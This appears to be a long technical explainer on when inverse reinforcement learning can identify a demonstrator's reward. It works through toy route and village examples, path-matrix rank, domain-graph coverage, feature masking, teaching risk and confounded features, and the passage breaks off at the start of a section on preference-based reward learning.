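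On the last day, only the immediate rewards matter. In X, the traveller stays with probability 0.73. The logarithm of the odds is 1, so staying in X must be worth 1 more than leaving it. In Y the odds are even, so staying and leaving are worth the same. The observer still doesn't know how the rewards in X compare with those in Y. On the first day, the traveller stays in X with probability 0.83, and the logarithm of the odds is 1.62. The immediate rewards are the same as on the last day, so the extra 0.62 must be the advantage of starting the last day in X instead of Y. With that number in the formula, the reward for staying in X is 1 higher than each of the other three rewards, and only the common constant remains unknown.

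*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) developed this into a general theory. Kim and colleagues pointed out that the familiar example of the constant reward had led people to think IRL can never identify a reward. In their setting, the task has a fixed number of steps and the reward function doesn't change from step to step. Cao and colleagues, who extended the theory, think these two assumptions are why so much more is identifiable.

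This is consistent with Magnac and Thesmar's finding that a final date does almost nothing to identify payoffs, because they include the date among the state variables, which lets payoffs change from one period to the next. Comparing the first day with the last then doesn't help, since staying in X might be worth 1 today and 5 tomorrow. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the formula for rewards that vary over time. It has a free number for every state at every step, except after the last one, where the value is 0. The deadline therefore helps identify the reward because it changes the behaviour while the reward is assumed to stay the same.

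These conditions are hard to meet in practice. The demonstrator has to know the deadline and plan for it, and the observer needs many trips with the same deadline to estimate a separate policy for each step. Choices made long before the deadline add little information about the reward. The deadline's effect on the soft-optimal values shrinks at least as fast as powers of γ, so with γ = 0.9, it is at most about 0.5 per cent of its original size when the deadline is fifty steps further away. If commuters will go on driving indefinitely, their demonstrations still leave one free number per state in the reward.

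### Returns, single rewards and the path matrix

Kim and colleagues distinguish two degrees of identifiability. Two rewards are trajectory equivalent if, for each starting state, their returns differ by the same amount on every possible trajectory from that state. They are state-action equivalent if they differ by the same amount for every state and action. A model is weakly identifiable if two rewards produce the same behaviour exactly when they are trajectory equivalent, and strongly identifiable if they do so exactly when they are state-action equivalent. An observer of a weakly identifiable model can therefore recover the returns of whole trajectories, up to a constant for each starting state. If the model is strongly identifiable, the observer can recover the reward for each state and action, up to one constant overall.

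Weak identifiability always holds when the demonstrator is soft-optimal, transitions are deterministic and there is a single starting state. This is because, as on the original routes, the ratio of two trajectories' probabilities gives the difference between their returns. It works for any γ because Kim and colleagues discount the rewards but not the entropy bonus. The routes with twelve unknowns are therefore weakly identifiable, but far from strongly identifiable.

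Getting from returns to individual rewards is a matter of solving linear equations. The path matrix has a row for every possible trajectory and a column for every state and action, and each entry counts how often the trajectory contains that state and action. For the two days in the villages it looks like this:

| Trip | Stay in X | Leave X | Stay in Y | Leave Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in X twice | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
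| Stay in X, then leave | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave X, then stay in Y | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Leave X, then leave Y | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Without discounting and with one starting state, a weakly identifiable model is strongly identifiable if and only if the rank of this matrix (the number of linearly independent rows) equals the number of columns. Here both numbers are 4. For the twelve cells, the matrix has three rows, so its rank can't exceed 3. Reaching the required rank of 12 would take at least twelve routes.

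### Loops and the domain graph

Adding more routes does not fully determine the reward if they all have the same structure. Suppose new links let the traveller switch freely between A, B and C after every cell. There are now 3⁴ = 81 routes, but the number of free directions only falls from ten to four. Every route has exactly one cell at each of the four positions, so adding 5 to all the first cells and subtracting 5 from all the second cells changes no return. More generally, each position can have its own constant added to all its cells, because this shifts every route's return by the same amount.

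Letting the traveller visit the same cell at different times reduces this ambiguity. If the trip ended after four steps wherever the traveller was, and the traveller could stand still and collect a cell's reward again, some trips would contain the first cell twice and no fourth cell. The constants for the positions would then have to be equal, so only one shared constant would remain undetermined.

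Kim and colleagues make this precise with the domain graph, which has a vertex for every state-action pair. An arrow leads from one pair to another if taking the first pair's action in its state can lead to the second pair's state. A starting vertex covers the graph in t steps if it can reach every vertex in exactly t steps, and a graph with such a vertex is t-coverable. The graph is strongly connected if there is a path from every vertex to every other, and aperiodic if no whole number above 1 divides the lengths of all its cycles.

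Their main theorem is about strongly connected graphs and assumes that trajectory-equivalent rewards always produce the same behaviour, as they do for soft-optimal demonstrators. The demonstrator makes T + 1 decisions, where T is the horizon.

- Sufficient: if the model is weakly identifiable, the graph is T₀-coverable and T ≥ 2T₀, then the model is strongly identifiable.
- Necessary: if the model is strongly identifiable, then it is weakly identifiable and the graph is coverable.

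A strongly connected graph is coverable exactly when it is aperiodic. A weakly identifiable model with such a graph is therefore strongly identifiable at all sufficiently long horizons if the graph is aperiodic, and at no horizon if it isn't. If the graph isn't strongly connected, coverage and T ≥ 2T₀ are still sufficient for strong identifiability, but coverage is no longer necessary. The bound on the horizon can also be higher than necessary. The villages' graph is coverable in two steps, so the theorem guarantees strong identifiability with five decisions, but the path matrix already has full rank with two.

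Identifying the reward fails on periodic graphs for the same reason as with the 81 routes. Suppose the traveller can't stay in either village but has a choice of two roads between them, so every trip alternates between X and Y. Adding c to both roads out of X and subtracting c from both roads out of Y doesn't change the return of any trip with an even number of steps, and it adds c to every trip from X with an odd number. Trips with the same start and length all change by the same amount, so no choice of horizon reveals the difference.

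Cao and colleagues prove a similar result by padding trips with loops. In their example with three places, a traveller can go from place 1 to 2 or 3, from 2 only to 1, and from 3 only to 2. Repeating the resulting two-step and three-step loops can fill any gap of two steps or more, so shortest paths of different lengths to different places can be extended into trips of equal length. With seven time points, for instance, trips can visit the three places (3, 2, 2), (3, 3, 1) and (4, 3, 0) times, and these counts are linearly independent. Actions don't need to be counted, because the choices at the last step already reveal everything except one value per place.

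A strongly connected graph is aperiodic if at least one action leaves the state unchanged. Kim and colleagues apply this to a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse cares about from its path through a maze of cheese, scents and traps. They advise making it possible for the mouse to stay where it is. This is easy to arrange, but the theory also requires that the mouse know when the session will end.

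An algorithm from 1977 checks for periodicity by finding the greatest common divisor of all cycle lengths, in time proportional to the number of arrows. If the graph isn't strongly connected, one can test for coverage by raising the matrix of transition probabilities between its N vertices to the power N² and checking that the row for a starting vertex has no zeros.

### When outcomes are random

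The graph conditions all assume weak identifiability, which can fail when transitions are random. Kim and colleagues give an extreme example. Whatever the agent does, the next state is equally likely to be any state. The reward is c everywhere except in one special state, where it is c + 10 for every action. The agent can't influence how often it visits that state, so the soft-optimal policy is to choose all actions with equal probability. A reward of c everywhere gives the same policy. Yet the two rewards give different returns on every trajectory that passes through the special state, and the difference varies between trajectories. The model therefore isn't even weakly identifiable, although every state can be reached from every other in one step.

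In the general formula, the bonus of 10 goes into v for the special state. No choice depends on v, since all actions have the same prospects.

Randomness interferes less with identifying the reward if the actions have sufficiently different effects. Cao and colleagues show that their results for deterministic environments still hold when every state has as many actions with linearly independent outcome probabilities as it has possible next states. Suitable combinations of actions then provide the same equations as deterministic moves would. The uniform example is as far as possible from meeting this condition because all its actions have the same outcome probabilities.

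The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024), in *Learning True Objectives*, derive an exact test that covers both random and deterministic transitions. For every step t and every state reachable at that step, they write down the equation

λ log πₜ(a | s) = r(s, a) + γE[vₜ₊₁(s′)] − vₜ(s).

The unknowns are the rewards, which are the same at every step, and the values, which vary by step. The test finds all changes to the unknowns that leave every left-hand side unchanged, and keeps only the reward part of each change. The model is strongly identifiable if and only if these reward changes form a one-dimensional space, which consists of adding the same constant to every reward. The computation takes polynomial time, whereas Cao and colleagues' own condition involves every possible sequence of actions, whose number grows exponentially with the horizon.

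Shehab and colleagues tried the exact test on a five-by-five grid with a horizon of 15. Each of four actions moves the agent in the intended direction with probability 0.9, and otherwise the agent moves to a random neighbouring cell or stays put. The test shows that the model is strongly identifiable from any starting cell. The sufficient condition above couldn't have established this, because it doesn't hold when an agent in the middle of the grid has five possible next cells but only four actions.

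When Shehab and colleagues removed the option of staying in the same cell, the reward was no longer strongly identifiable. The reason is the same as in the example of the two villages without a day of rest. If the cells are coloured like a chessboard, every move now goes from black to white or from white to black. A matching penalty on all white cells can then cancel out a bonus on all black cells, so an observer can't detect the combination.

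## How the choice of features helps identification and how it hides structure

When each of the twelve cells had its own reward, the soft-optimal traveller's choices left ten directions of the reward undetermined. With one weight for each kind of ground, the same choices left only the common constant undetermined. The difference is due entirely to the feature map's assumption that any two grass cells have the same reward. Whether such an assumption helps depends on whether the data single out one set of weights and whether any set of weights can express the true reward. A small feature map makes the first more likely but the second less likely.

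### Multiplying routes by features

Let r be the column of rewards for the twelve cells. Let Δ be a matrix with a column for each cell and two rows, one for A minus B and one for B minus C. The row for A minus B has 1 for each cell on A, −1 for each cell on B and 0 for each cell on C. Then Δr = y, where y = (2, 4) contains the differences in return between the routes. The observer knows these differences from the soft-optimal traveller's route probabilities.

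The feature map is a second matrix, F, with a row for each cell and a column for each feature. The row for a grass cell is (0, 1, 0). Since r = Fw, the equations become

ΔFw = y,

and multiplying the two matrices gives

| | Road | Grass | Mud |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| B minus C | 0 | 2 | −2 |

The data constrain the weights only through the product of ΔF and the weights, so two sets of weights that differ by a vector v with ΔFv = 0 produce the same behaviour. The number of free directions is the number of weights minus the rank of ΔF, which here is 3 − 2 = 1. The free direction is (1, 1, 1), which corresponds to adding the same constant to every weight.

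The rank of a product can't exceed the rank of either factor. With three routes, Δ has rank 2, so we can learn at most two numbers about the reward, however good the features are. With two features, F has rank at most 2, so even a thousand routes would give us at most two numbers.

A direction v can be free for two reasons. If Fv = 0, the features are redundant, which is harmless. For example, someone who adds "off-road" as a fourth feature alongside grass and mud can raise its weight by 1 and lower the other two by 1 without changing the reward of any cell. If Fv ≠ 0 but ΔFv = 0, the cell rewards do change, but the available routes don't reveal it. That can cause errors later, as the constant did when the two-cell shortcut opened.

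The next table compares five feature maps for the same three routes. The second map splits mud into shallow and deep, and we assume that route C has one cell of each. The last map's only feature is the number of benches along the route, and we assume that the routes differ in this number.

| Feature map | Weights | Rank of ΔF | Free directions | Can it express the true reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
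| Every cell separate | 12 | 2 | 10 | yes |
| Road, grass, shallow mud, deep mud | 4 | 2 | 2 | yes |
| Road, grass, mud | 3 | 2 | 1 | yes |
| Road, off-road | 2 | 1 | 1 | no |
| Benches | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* recommends restricting the reward to chosen features because a smaller set makes the reward easier to identify and people can interpret the weights. The table supports the first point. Merging features removes candidate rewards, so it can never make the reward harder to identify, but it can remove the true reward along with the wrong ones. For example, the benches score best for uniqueness in the table but are unrelated to what the traveller wants.

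### Merging grass and mud

Suppose the observer's feature map has only road and off-road. Routes B and C now have the same features, one road cell and three off-road cells each. The row for A minus B becomes (2, −2), and the row for B minus C becomes (0, 0). There are two weights and the rank is 1, so again only the constant is free, and a uniqueness test gives the same result for this map as for the one with three kinds of ground.

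The equations ΔFw = y have no solution, however, because the second one is 0 = 4. An observer who tried to solve them exactly would notice this. Most methods instead maximise the likelihood of the observed trips, which gives an answer even when no weights fit. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of IRL for route and activity choice, gives the gradient of the log-likelihood as the average feature counts in the data minus the expected feature counts under the model. Fitting stops when the two are equal.

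Set the weight on road to 0 and call the weight on off-road u. The traveller crosses one off-road cell on 87.9 per cent of trips and three on the rest. The model matches this average when it gives route A the right probability, so that

exp(u) / (exp(u) + 2 exp(3u)) = 0.879,

which gives u ≈ −1.34.

| Route | Road | Off-road | True probability | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 0.879 | 0.879 |
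| B | 1 | 3 | 0.119 | 0.061 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 0.002 | 0.061 |

The feature counts match exactly, but the model gives routes B and C equal probability, even though the traveller takes B about 55 times as often as C.

The estimate lies between the true weights on grass (−1) and mud (−3), but an average weighted by experience would be very close to −1, since the traveller hardly ever meets mud. The fitted weight is lower because the model has to divide the 12 per cent of trips that don't use A equally between two routes. Each route then seems about half as popular as B really is, so off-road ground seems worse than grass.

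As long as A is open, a robot with these weights correctly takes A. If A closes, the robot has no reason to prefer B to C, and choosing by coin toss loses it 2 on average. Now suppose that A and C are closed and a new route D opens, with two road cells and two mud cells. The robot values D at about −2.7 and B at −4.0, so it takes D. The true returns are −6 for D and −3 for B, so it loses 3. The unknown constant does not contribute to the mistake, because all these routes have four cells.

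We call this masking. The map gives the same features to situations whose rewards differ, so data that could tell them apart no longer do. The trips contain the information that mud is worse than grass, and the finer map recovers it from the very same trips. (Teaching risk, the length of the part of the true unit weight vector that the learner's features can't see, is one way to measure how much a map leaves out.)

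The number −1.34 also depends on how the observer fits it. EconIRL's *Reward Projection and Feature Rank*, part of a software library's documentation, explains that when the features can't express the reward, the estimate is a weighted projection, meaning the set of feature weights that best fits the observed differences, given how much each difference counts. The merged map predicts the same difference, −2u, between A and B as between A and C, but the true differences are 2 and 6. Counting only the first gives u = −1, counting only the second gives −3, and counting both equally in a least-squares fit gives −2. None of these is the traveller's dislike of off-road ground, because the traveller has no single dislike of it.

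### Which checks find the fault

Some common checks of a fitted reward pass here, and others fail.

| Check | Result with the merged map | Finds the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Are the weights unique up to a constant? | yes | no |
| Do the feature counts match? | exactly | no |
| Does the model predict how often the traveller takes the best route? | 0.879 predicted and observed | no |
| Does it predict how often the traveller takes each route? | B and C are wrong | yes |
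| Does it predict quantities outside the map, such as mud cells per trip? | 0.121 predicted, 0.004 observed | yes |
| Does the estimate stay the same without the trips that used C? | it moves from −1.34 to −1 | yes |
| Does it predict a choice between B and D? | D 79 per cent of the time, but the traveller takes B 95 per cent of the time | yes |

Matching feature counts is weak evidence because fitting stops when the counts match. A model fitted to the number of benches would match the average number of benches in the demonstrations.

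Rawat and Rust cite a 2004 result by Abbeel and Ng that matching the expert's expected feature counts is enough to imitate the expert, though it doesn't identify the weights. This guarantee depends on the return being a weighted sum of feature counts, so it fails when the true reward isn't a weighted sum of the features. The soft-optimal traveller averages a return of −1.25, while someone following the fitted probabilities would average −1.48 because they would go through the mud far too often. Rawat and Rust also write that features "inevitably miss factors the expert cared about", so the true reward usually isn't a weighted sum of the features, and the question is how much the missing factors affect the result.

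More data don't help if no reward in the chosen class explains the demonstrator, because the estimate only converges to the best value within that class. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that this convergence is fast if the loss, the quantity that fitting minimises, curves upwards in every direction of weight space. Two sets of weights give the same behaviour exactly when they differ along a flat direction, and the flat directions are the same at every point. On the three routes, the curvature is the variance of the feature counts across trips under the model, so the flat directions are those with ΔFv = 0. The merged map has no flat direction once the road weight is set to 0, so the estimate converges quickly to a single value.

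That best value is −1.34. After 10,000 trips the estimate's standard error is about 0.015, so an observer would report a narrow interval that contains neither −1 nor −3. Part of the theorem's bound on the mismatch between the demonstrator's trips and the model's shrinks with more trips. The rest doesn't shrink, because it is the mismatch that remains under the best weights the map allows.

The checks that find the fault all compare the model with something the fitting didn't force it to match. They don't need much data. In 100 trips, the traveller would take B about 12 times and probably never take C. If B and C were equally likely, the chance of all 12 trips using B would be 1 in 4,096. Refitting without the trips that used C works as a check because a soft-optimal traveller's odds between A and B don't depend on whether C is available. With the right features, the estimated difference between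 road and grass would therefore stay the same.

### When the available routes can't show the fault

Except for the choice between B and D, all the successful checks depend on the traveller having avoided C when it was available. If the traveller had only ever had A and B to choose from, the merged map would fit perfectly with an off-road weight of −1. It would correctly predict how often each route is taken and that no trip crosses mud cells. The equations would have an exact solution, unique up to the constant. A robot with these weights would still value D at −2 and B at −3, so it would take D and lose 3.

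The finer map fits no better than the merged map, but it is better here because it shows the observer that these routes reveal nothing about mud. Its matrix ΔF has the single row (2, −2, 0), so the rank is 1. Since there are three weights, two directions are free. The observer can add the same constant to every weight or change the weight on mud alone without affecting the fit. With the merged map, the observer gets a definite value for mud that comes entirely from the decision to treat it like grass.

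The rank is therefore worth computing for the finest map one can write down, even if one then fits a coarser map. The linear combinations of the rows of ΔF form the feature-difference span, the directions in weight space along which the available trajectories differ in their feature counts. The data determine how much better grass is than mud exactly when (0, 1, −1) lies in that span. It does when all three routes are available, since it is half of the row for B minus C. If only A and B are available, it lies outside the span, so the data can't support or refute merging grass and mud.

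There is still good reason to merge features, because an observer using the fine map has to estimate how bad mud is from the few trips that use C. After 10,000 trips, the standard error of the difference between grass and mud is about 0.11, seven times that of the merged weight. With only 100 trips, probably none would use C. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that when each action has one outcome and the features can express the reward, the squared error of the weights is proportional to the number of features divided by the number of demonstrations. An observer with few trips and many kinds of ground therefore has to merge some kinds. The merged weights are then safe for choosing between routes with a mix of ground similar to that of the observed routes, but D's mix is different.

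### Features in any single environment

Comparing routes through the matrix Δ works when each action has one possible outcome. When outcomes are random, the exact test by Shehab and colleagues replaces it. To include features, one takes the reward changes that leave the policy unchanged and keeps only those that are weighted sums of the features. For the three routes, the reward changes that leave the policy unchanged are those with Δr = 0, so keeping only the weighted sums r = Fv gives ΔFv = 0 again. A similar rank condition exists for two experts in different environments.

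The same step applies to the rewards themselves. Shehab and colleagues take all rewards that produce the observed policy and keep those that the features can express. If none are left, as with the merged map with all three routes, no reward that the features can express explains the behaviour.

Cao and colleagues write that replacing states with features helps in fitting a model but "does not significantly change the problem considered". That is reasonable if the features just take the place of the states and the reward can be any function of them. It doesn't hold if the reward must be a weighted sum of a few fixed features, because that restriction can reduce ten free directions to one.

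The choice of features can even remove the ambiguity about an added constant. If no weighted sum of the features is the same everywhere, adding a constant to a reward gives one that the features can't express, so the data may leave exactly one reward. In the route example, the observer could drop the road feature, keep grass and mud, and get weights of exactly −1 and −3. These weights are exact only because dropping the feature assumes that a road cell is worth 0. A traveller with weights of −3, −4 and −6 would make the same observed choices and lead to the same estimates, which would wrongly predict that this traveller avoids the two-cell shortcut.

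Shehab and colleagues tested the effect of features on a five-by-five grid with a wall that lets an agent in the left column move only upwards. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and makes 15 moves. Without features, the reward isn't strongly identifiable, because changing the rewards along the left column doesn't have to affect the optimal policy. They then assumed that the reward depends on two landmarks, a burger joint and a charging station, with the negative distance to each as a feature. The reward became identifiable for all four landmark placements that they tried, exactly in three cases and up to a constant in the fourth. A constant can remain only if some weighted sum of the two distances is the same in every cell, as when the landmarks are in opposite corners and the distances always add up to 8.

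Shehab and colleagues conclude that their results can help people choose features that make a reward identifiable. This is useful for designing an experiment, such as deciding where to put the landmarks, but it is a risky way to choose what the reward may depend on. In this experiment, the rewards in the left column are known only because the distance features tie them to rewards elsewhere. If the agent also hated a puddle in that column, its behaviour wouldn't show it and the features couldn't represent it, but the reward would still pass the identifiability test.

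With a limited number of demonstrations, the observer has only an estimate of the policy, so exact equations will usually have no solution even if the features are right. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* therefore allows each equation an error that depends on how often the demonstrator was seen in that state. This tolerance has to be large enough to admit the true reward, but a large tolerance also admits wrong ones. The paper's formula gives a finite tolerance for an action only if its observed frequency is above √(log(2/(1 − δ))/(2n)), where n is the number of observations and δ the confidence level. For route C at 95 per cent confidence, that takes about 390,000 trips. Until then the method does not constrain C, even though counting the trips by B and C exposes the merged map after about a hundred trips.

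An experiment in the same paper shows a similar effect over time. The reward switched five times during each run, and the algorithm searched for the reward with the fewest switches that was compatible with the data. Given the exact policy, it found all five switches. With 200,000 demonstrations it found 1.1 on average, and it needed eight million to find all five every time. When the data were noisy, the simplest compatible reward merged periods in which the true rewards differed.

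### Rewards that depend only on the state

A common restriction is to let the reward depend on the state but not on the action. This is also a feature map, but it merges actions instead of kinds of ground. Every action in a given state then has the same immediate reward, which cancels when those actions are compared. EconIRL warns that only differences in where the actions lead can then provide information about the weights.

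Cao and colleagues derive exact conditions for this case. As before, λ times the logarithm of the odds between two actions must equal γ times the difference between the expected values of their next states. A state-only reward can explain the policy exactly when a single value function v satisfies all these equations. The reward is then unique up to a constant exactly when constants are the only functions of the state whose expected value is the same after every action. This condition depends only on the transition probabilities, so the observer can check it before collecting any data. In matrix form, subtracting one action's transition matrix from each of the others and stacking the differences must give a matrix whose rank is one less than the number of states.

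In a version of the two-village example with no deadline, γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, a day that starts in X has reward 1 and a day that starts in Y has reward 0, whatever the traveller does. Both villages offer the same two destinations, so the traveller should choose X with probability 0.71 from either one. Dividing the log odds of that choice, 0.9, by γ gives a difference in value of 1 between the villages, which here is also the difference in reward.

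Now suppose, as in the earlier example, that only staying in X is worth 1. The traveller then stays in X with probability 0.84 but moves from Y to X with probability 0.67. A state-only reward would make these probabilities equal, so the observer knows the restriction is wrong. Cao and colleagues suggest then using the v that comes closest to satisfying the equations, which makes the reward depend on actions as little as possible in a least-squares sense. Here the resulting reward is about 1.06 higher in X than in Y, with a penalty of 0.5 for every move. It reproduces the behaviour perfectly, but it describes someone who dislikes travelling, whereas the true traveller only likes staying in X.

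This test is possible in the villages because the traveller has a choice in both. On the three routes, the traveller chooses only once, at the start, so some state-only reward fits whatever the choice probabilities are. If the traveller avoided C because the turn onto it is dangerous, a state-only reward would penalise the ground along C instead. The data couldn't correct this, and the robot would avoid the same kind of ground on other routes.

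Adversarial IRL often uses state-only rewards in the hope that they will transfer to new environments. It splits its learned score into a reward g(s) and a shaping term, γh(s′) − h(s). According to Kang, this split recovers the reward only under four conditions: the true reward depends only on the state, each action has a single outcome, the states are sufficiently connected and covered by the data, and training reaches its exact optimum. If any condition fails, the reward is again ambiguous up to shaping. Random outcomes are common, and it is hard to confirm in practice that training reached the exact optimum, so the form of the score isn't a reason to trust the learned reward.

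### Learned features

An observer who doesn't want to write a feature map by hand can try to learn one together with the weights, but the weights then lose their individual meaning. For example, the traveller's reward is −1 times grass plus −3 times mud. It is also −1 times off-road plus −2 times mud, because off-road cells are the grass and mud cells together. Every cell has the same reward in both versions, but the weight on mud differs. More generally, if U is a matrix of features and α the weights, then Uα = (UA)(A⁻¹α) for any invertible matrix A, so infinitely many pairs of features and weights give the same reward.

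*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* learns features from a demonstrator whose reward changes over time. The reward at step t is Uαₜ, where the features U stay the same and the weights αₜ change. The method makes the reward at each step a column of a matrix, and looks for the matrix of lowest rank that reproduces the policy. The rank is the number of features needed. Minimising rank is computationally hard, so the method uses a standard substitute, minimising the sum of the matrix's singular values. The reward has to change over time because otherwise all columns could be the same, the rank would be 1, and the only learned feature would be the reward itself.

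The test was a five-by-five grid with two true features, one for a home cell and one for a water cell, whose weights drifted randomly over 50 steps. The method recovered both features well, but to show this, the researchers first had to choose, from infinitely many equivalent versions, the one that lined up with the true features. Someone who doesn't know the true features can't make that choice, so they shouldn't read a learned weight as the importance of anything in particular.

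The learned reward as a whole can still be useful. The researchers took the rewards learned from the exact policy in the open grid and optimised them in two new grids, one with barriers and one with cells that are hard to leave. They scored each resulting policy by the log-likelihood it assigned to the behaviour of an agent with the true reward, so higher scores are better.

| Policy | Grid with barriers | Grid with sticky cells |
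|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the true reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Optimal for the reward with learned features | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Old policy from the open grid, reused | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| Optimal for a single fixed reward with the true features | −1.324 | −1.328 |

The last method had the correct features but still did worse than reusing the old policy, because it assumed that the weights never change. A method with the correct features can still do badly if it restricts the reward wrongly in some other way.

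Neural networks add a further ambiguity. EconIRL points out that reordering a network's hidden units, for instance, changes its parameters but not the reward it computes. It recommends comparing networks by the rewards they assign to states and actions, never by their parameters.

At best, the true features can be recovered up to an invertible linear transformation, and this is possible under some conditions. Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that practise many behaviours, called skills, without any reward. A network learns features that it uses to predict, from two successive observations, which skill the agent was using. Reizinger and colleagues prove that changes in the learned features are a linear transformation of changes in the true state. The proof requires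 skills that differ enough for each transition to reveal the skill behind it, and a network that compares features with skills by an inner product, a sum of products of their entries. An agent that acts as randomly as possible doesn't meet the first requirement, since it behaves the same way under every skill. In experiments with simulated robots, the method recovered the true features both from the robots' states and from images.

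If the transformation is invertible, the learned features can express exactly the same rewards as the true ones, and ΔF has the same rank, so the two feature maps are equally good for inferring a reward. But the true features here are the coordinates of the state, such as a robot's position, and a reward need not be a weighted sum of coordinates. Suppose a robot has learned its position in a field perfectly, and there is a patch of mud in the middle. A weighted sum of its coordinates can make the reward rise towards the east or fall towards the north, but it can't make the reward low in the middle and high on every side.

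## When features are missing or left open by the data

The robot in the muddy field has a feature map that lacks a feature its reward depends on. The learned reward can also be wrong when the map contains the right feature, because the demonstrations may never constrain that feature's weight, or the feature may always change together with an irrelevant one. In all three cases the learned reward can fit the data well and fail later, but the remedies differ.

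| Fault | Example on the routes | What the data determine | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feature is missing | The map has only road and off-road | One weight for off-road, which can't be right for both grass and mud | Add a feature |
| The data leave the feature open | Mud is in the map, but only A and B exist | Nothing about mud | Observe choices that involve mud, or ask |
| The feature moves together with an irrelevant one | Every mud cell has a warning sign | Only the sum of the weights on mud and signs | Find mud without signs, or ask which of the two matters |

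In the example with the signs, the observer adds the number of warning signs as a fourth feature, although the traveller doesn't care about signs. Every route has as many signs as mud cells, so if road is worth 0, the weights on mud and signs must add up to −3. A fit may put the whole −3 on signs. Suppose that A and C close and route D opens, with two road cells, two mud cells and no signs. A robot with these weights values D at 0 and B at −3, so it takes D and loses 3. Many fitting methods favour small weights and would split the penalty equally, so B and D would tie.

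The rank of ΔF shows that mud and signs are confounded, just as it showed that the data left the weight on mud open. It can't show that a feature is missing, because a missing feature has no column in the matrix.

### Teaching risk

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, measure how much harm missing features can do. In their setting, a teacher knows the true reward and demonstrates a policy to a learner with different features. The true reward of a state is the weighted sum w*·φ(s), with w* scaled to length 1. The learner receives Aφ(s) in place of φ(s), where A is a matrix. If Av = 0 for some direction v, then two policies whose feature counts differ only by a multiple of v are identical as far as the learner can tell. The teaching risk is

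ρ = max w*·v, over all v with Av = 0 and length at most 1.

This is the length of the part of w* in the directions hidden from the learner. It is 0 if the learner's features can express the whole reward and 1 if they can express none of it.

With the merged map of road and off-road, the hidden direction is the difference between grass and mud, v = (0, 1, −1)/√2. The true weights scaled to length 1 are (0, −1, −3)/√10, so the teaching risk is 2/√20, or about 0.45.

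If the learner matches the teacher's feature counts exactly in its own features, its true return differs from the teacher's by at most ρ times the distance between their true feature counts. The counts of B and C differ by (0, 2, −2), which has length 2.83. Multiplying this by 0.447, and by √10 to undo the scaling, gives 4, which is exactly the difference between the returns of B and C. When the match is only approximate, with an error below ε in the learner's features, Haug and colleagues prove that the difference in return is less than

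ε/σ(A) + ρD.

D is the largest distance between the feature counts of any two policies. σ(A) is the smallest factor by which A scales the length of a vector perpendicular to the hidden directions.

A low teaching risk ρ can mislead unless it is read together with the size of the weights. Adding 10 to all three weights doesn't affect the choice between four-cell routes, but it lengthens the weight vector, which lowers ρ from 0.45 to 0.09. The possible loss from confusing B with C is still 4.

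Haug and colleagues also prove that whenever ρ is above 0, the truly optimal policy is not optimal under any reward the learner can express. They assume that the set of achievable feature counts has a smooth boundary. With finitely many states and actions, the set has corners and the conclusion can fail. It fails for the merged map, where A is still the best route under the fitted weights.

### When a worse demonstration is safer

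Haug and colleagues illustrate the problem with a row of five cells, with rewards proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 from left to right. The agent starts in a random cell and must move one cell left or right at every step. The learner's only feature records whether the agent is in the middle cell. Since that cell has a reward of 0, the feature captures nothing of the reward, and the teaching risk is 1.

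The optimal policy heads right and then alternates between the last two cells, earning 0.75 per step in the long run. Its mirror image heads left and alternates between the first two, earning −0.75. Both pass through the middle cell equally often, so if the teacher demonstrates the optimal policy, a learner that matches feature counts may end up with either. Suppose the teacher instead demonstrates a poorer policy, which goes to the middle cell and then alternates between it and the cell to its right, earning 0.25. The only other deterministic policy with the same feature count is its mirror image, which earns −0.25. The learner's worst case is therefore better after watching the poorer policy (−0.25) than after watching the optimal one (−0.75).

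This advantage exists only in the worst case. If the learner is equally likely to adopt the demonstrated policy or its mirror image, the expected return is 0 for both demonstrations. The poorer demonstration reduces how much the learner can gain or lose, but it doesn't make the learner more likely to choose correctly.

A better remedy is to give the learner another feature. A feature that marks the rightmost cell lowers the teaching risk only from 1 to 0.77, but it is enough to distinguish the optimal policy from its mirror image. For a machine, adding a feature could mean installing a sensor. Haug and colleagues assume that the teacher chooses from a fixed list of features. In each round, their greedy method adds the feature that lowers the teaching risk most, and the learner then retrains to match the demonstrations.

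The experiments tested the greedy method on 20-by-20 grids divided into 100 blocks, each with its own random reward. The teacher had 70 random features to choose from. Over 100 runs, the greedy method did clearly better than adding features at random. It did slightly worse than a method that simulates the learner's training with each remaining feature in turn and picks the one with the best result, but that method takes far longer and requires the teacher to know the learner's algorithm. On a smaller grid with a few very good blocks and a few obstacles, the greedy method usually taught the learner about one of those blocks or obstacles first.

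In a further test with random feature maps, the learners' performance varied less as the teaching risk fell. Many learners with a fairly high risk also did well, so the bound is pessimistic. These learners did especially well with little discounting, because a learner that can recognise a single good place then has time to reach it.

The greedy method requires the teacher to know the true weights. It suits an engineer who knows what a car should pay attention to and has to decide which sensor to add. An observer who is still inferring the weights can compute the teaching risk only for particular guesses at the weights.

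### Features that move together

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, carried out the first systematic experiments on rewards that rely on the wrong features. They used comparisons between trajectories in simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to bring its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings food to a person's mouth with a spoon, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a person's arm.

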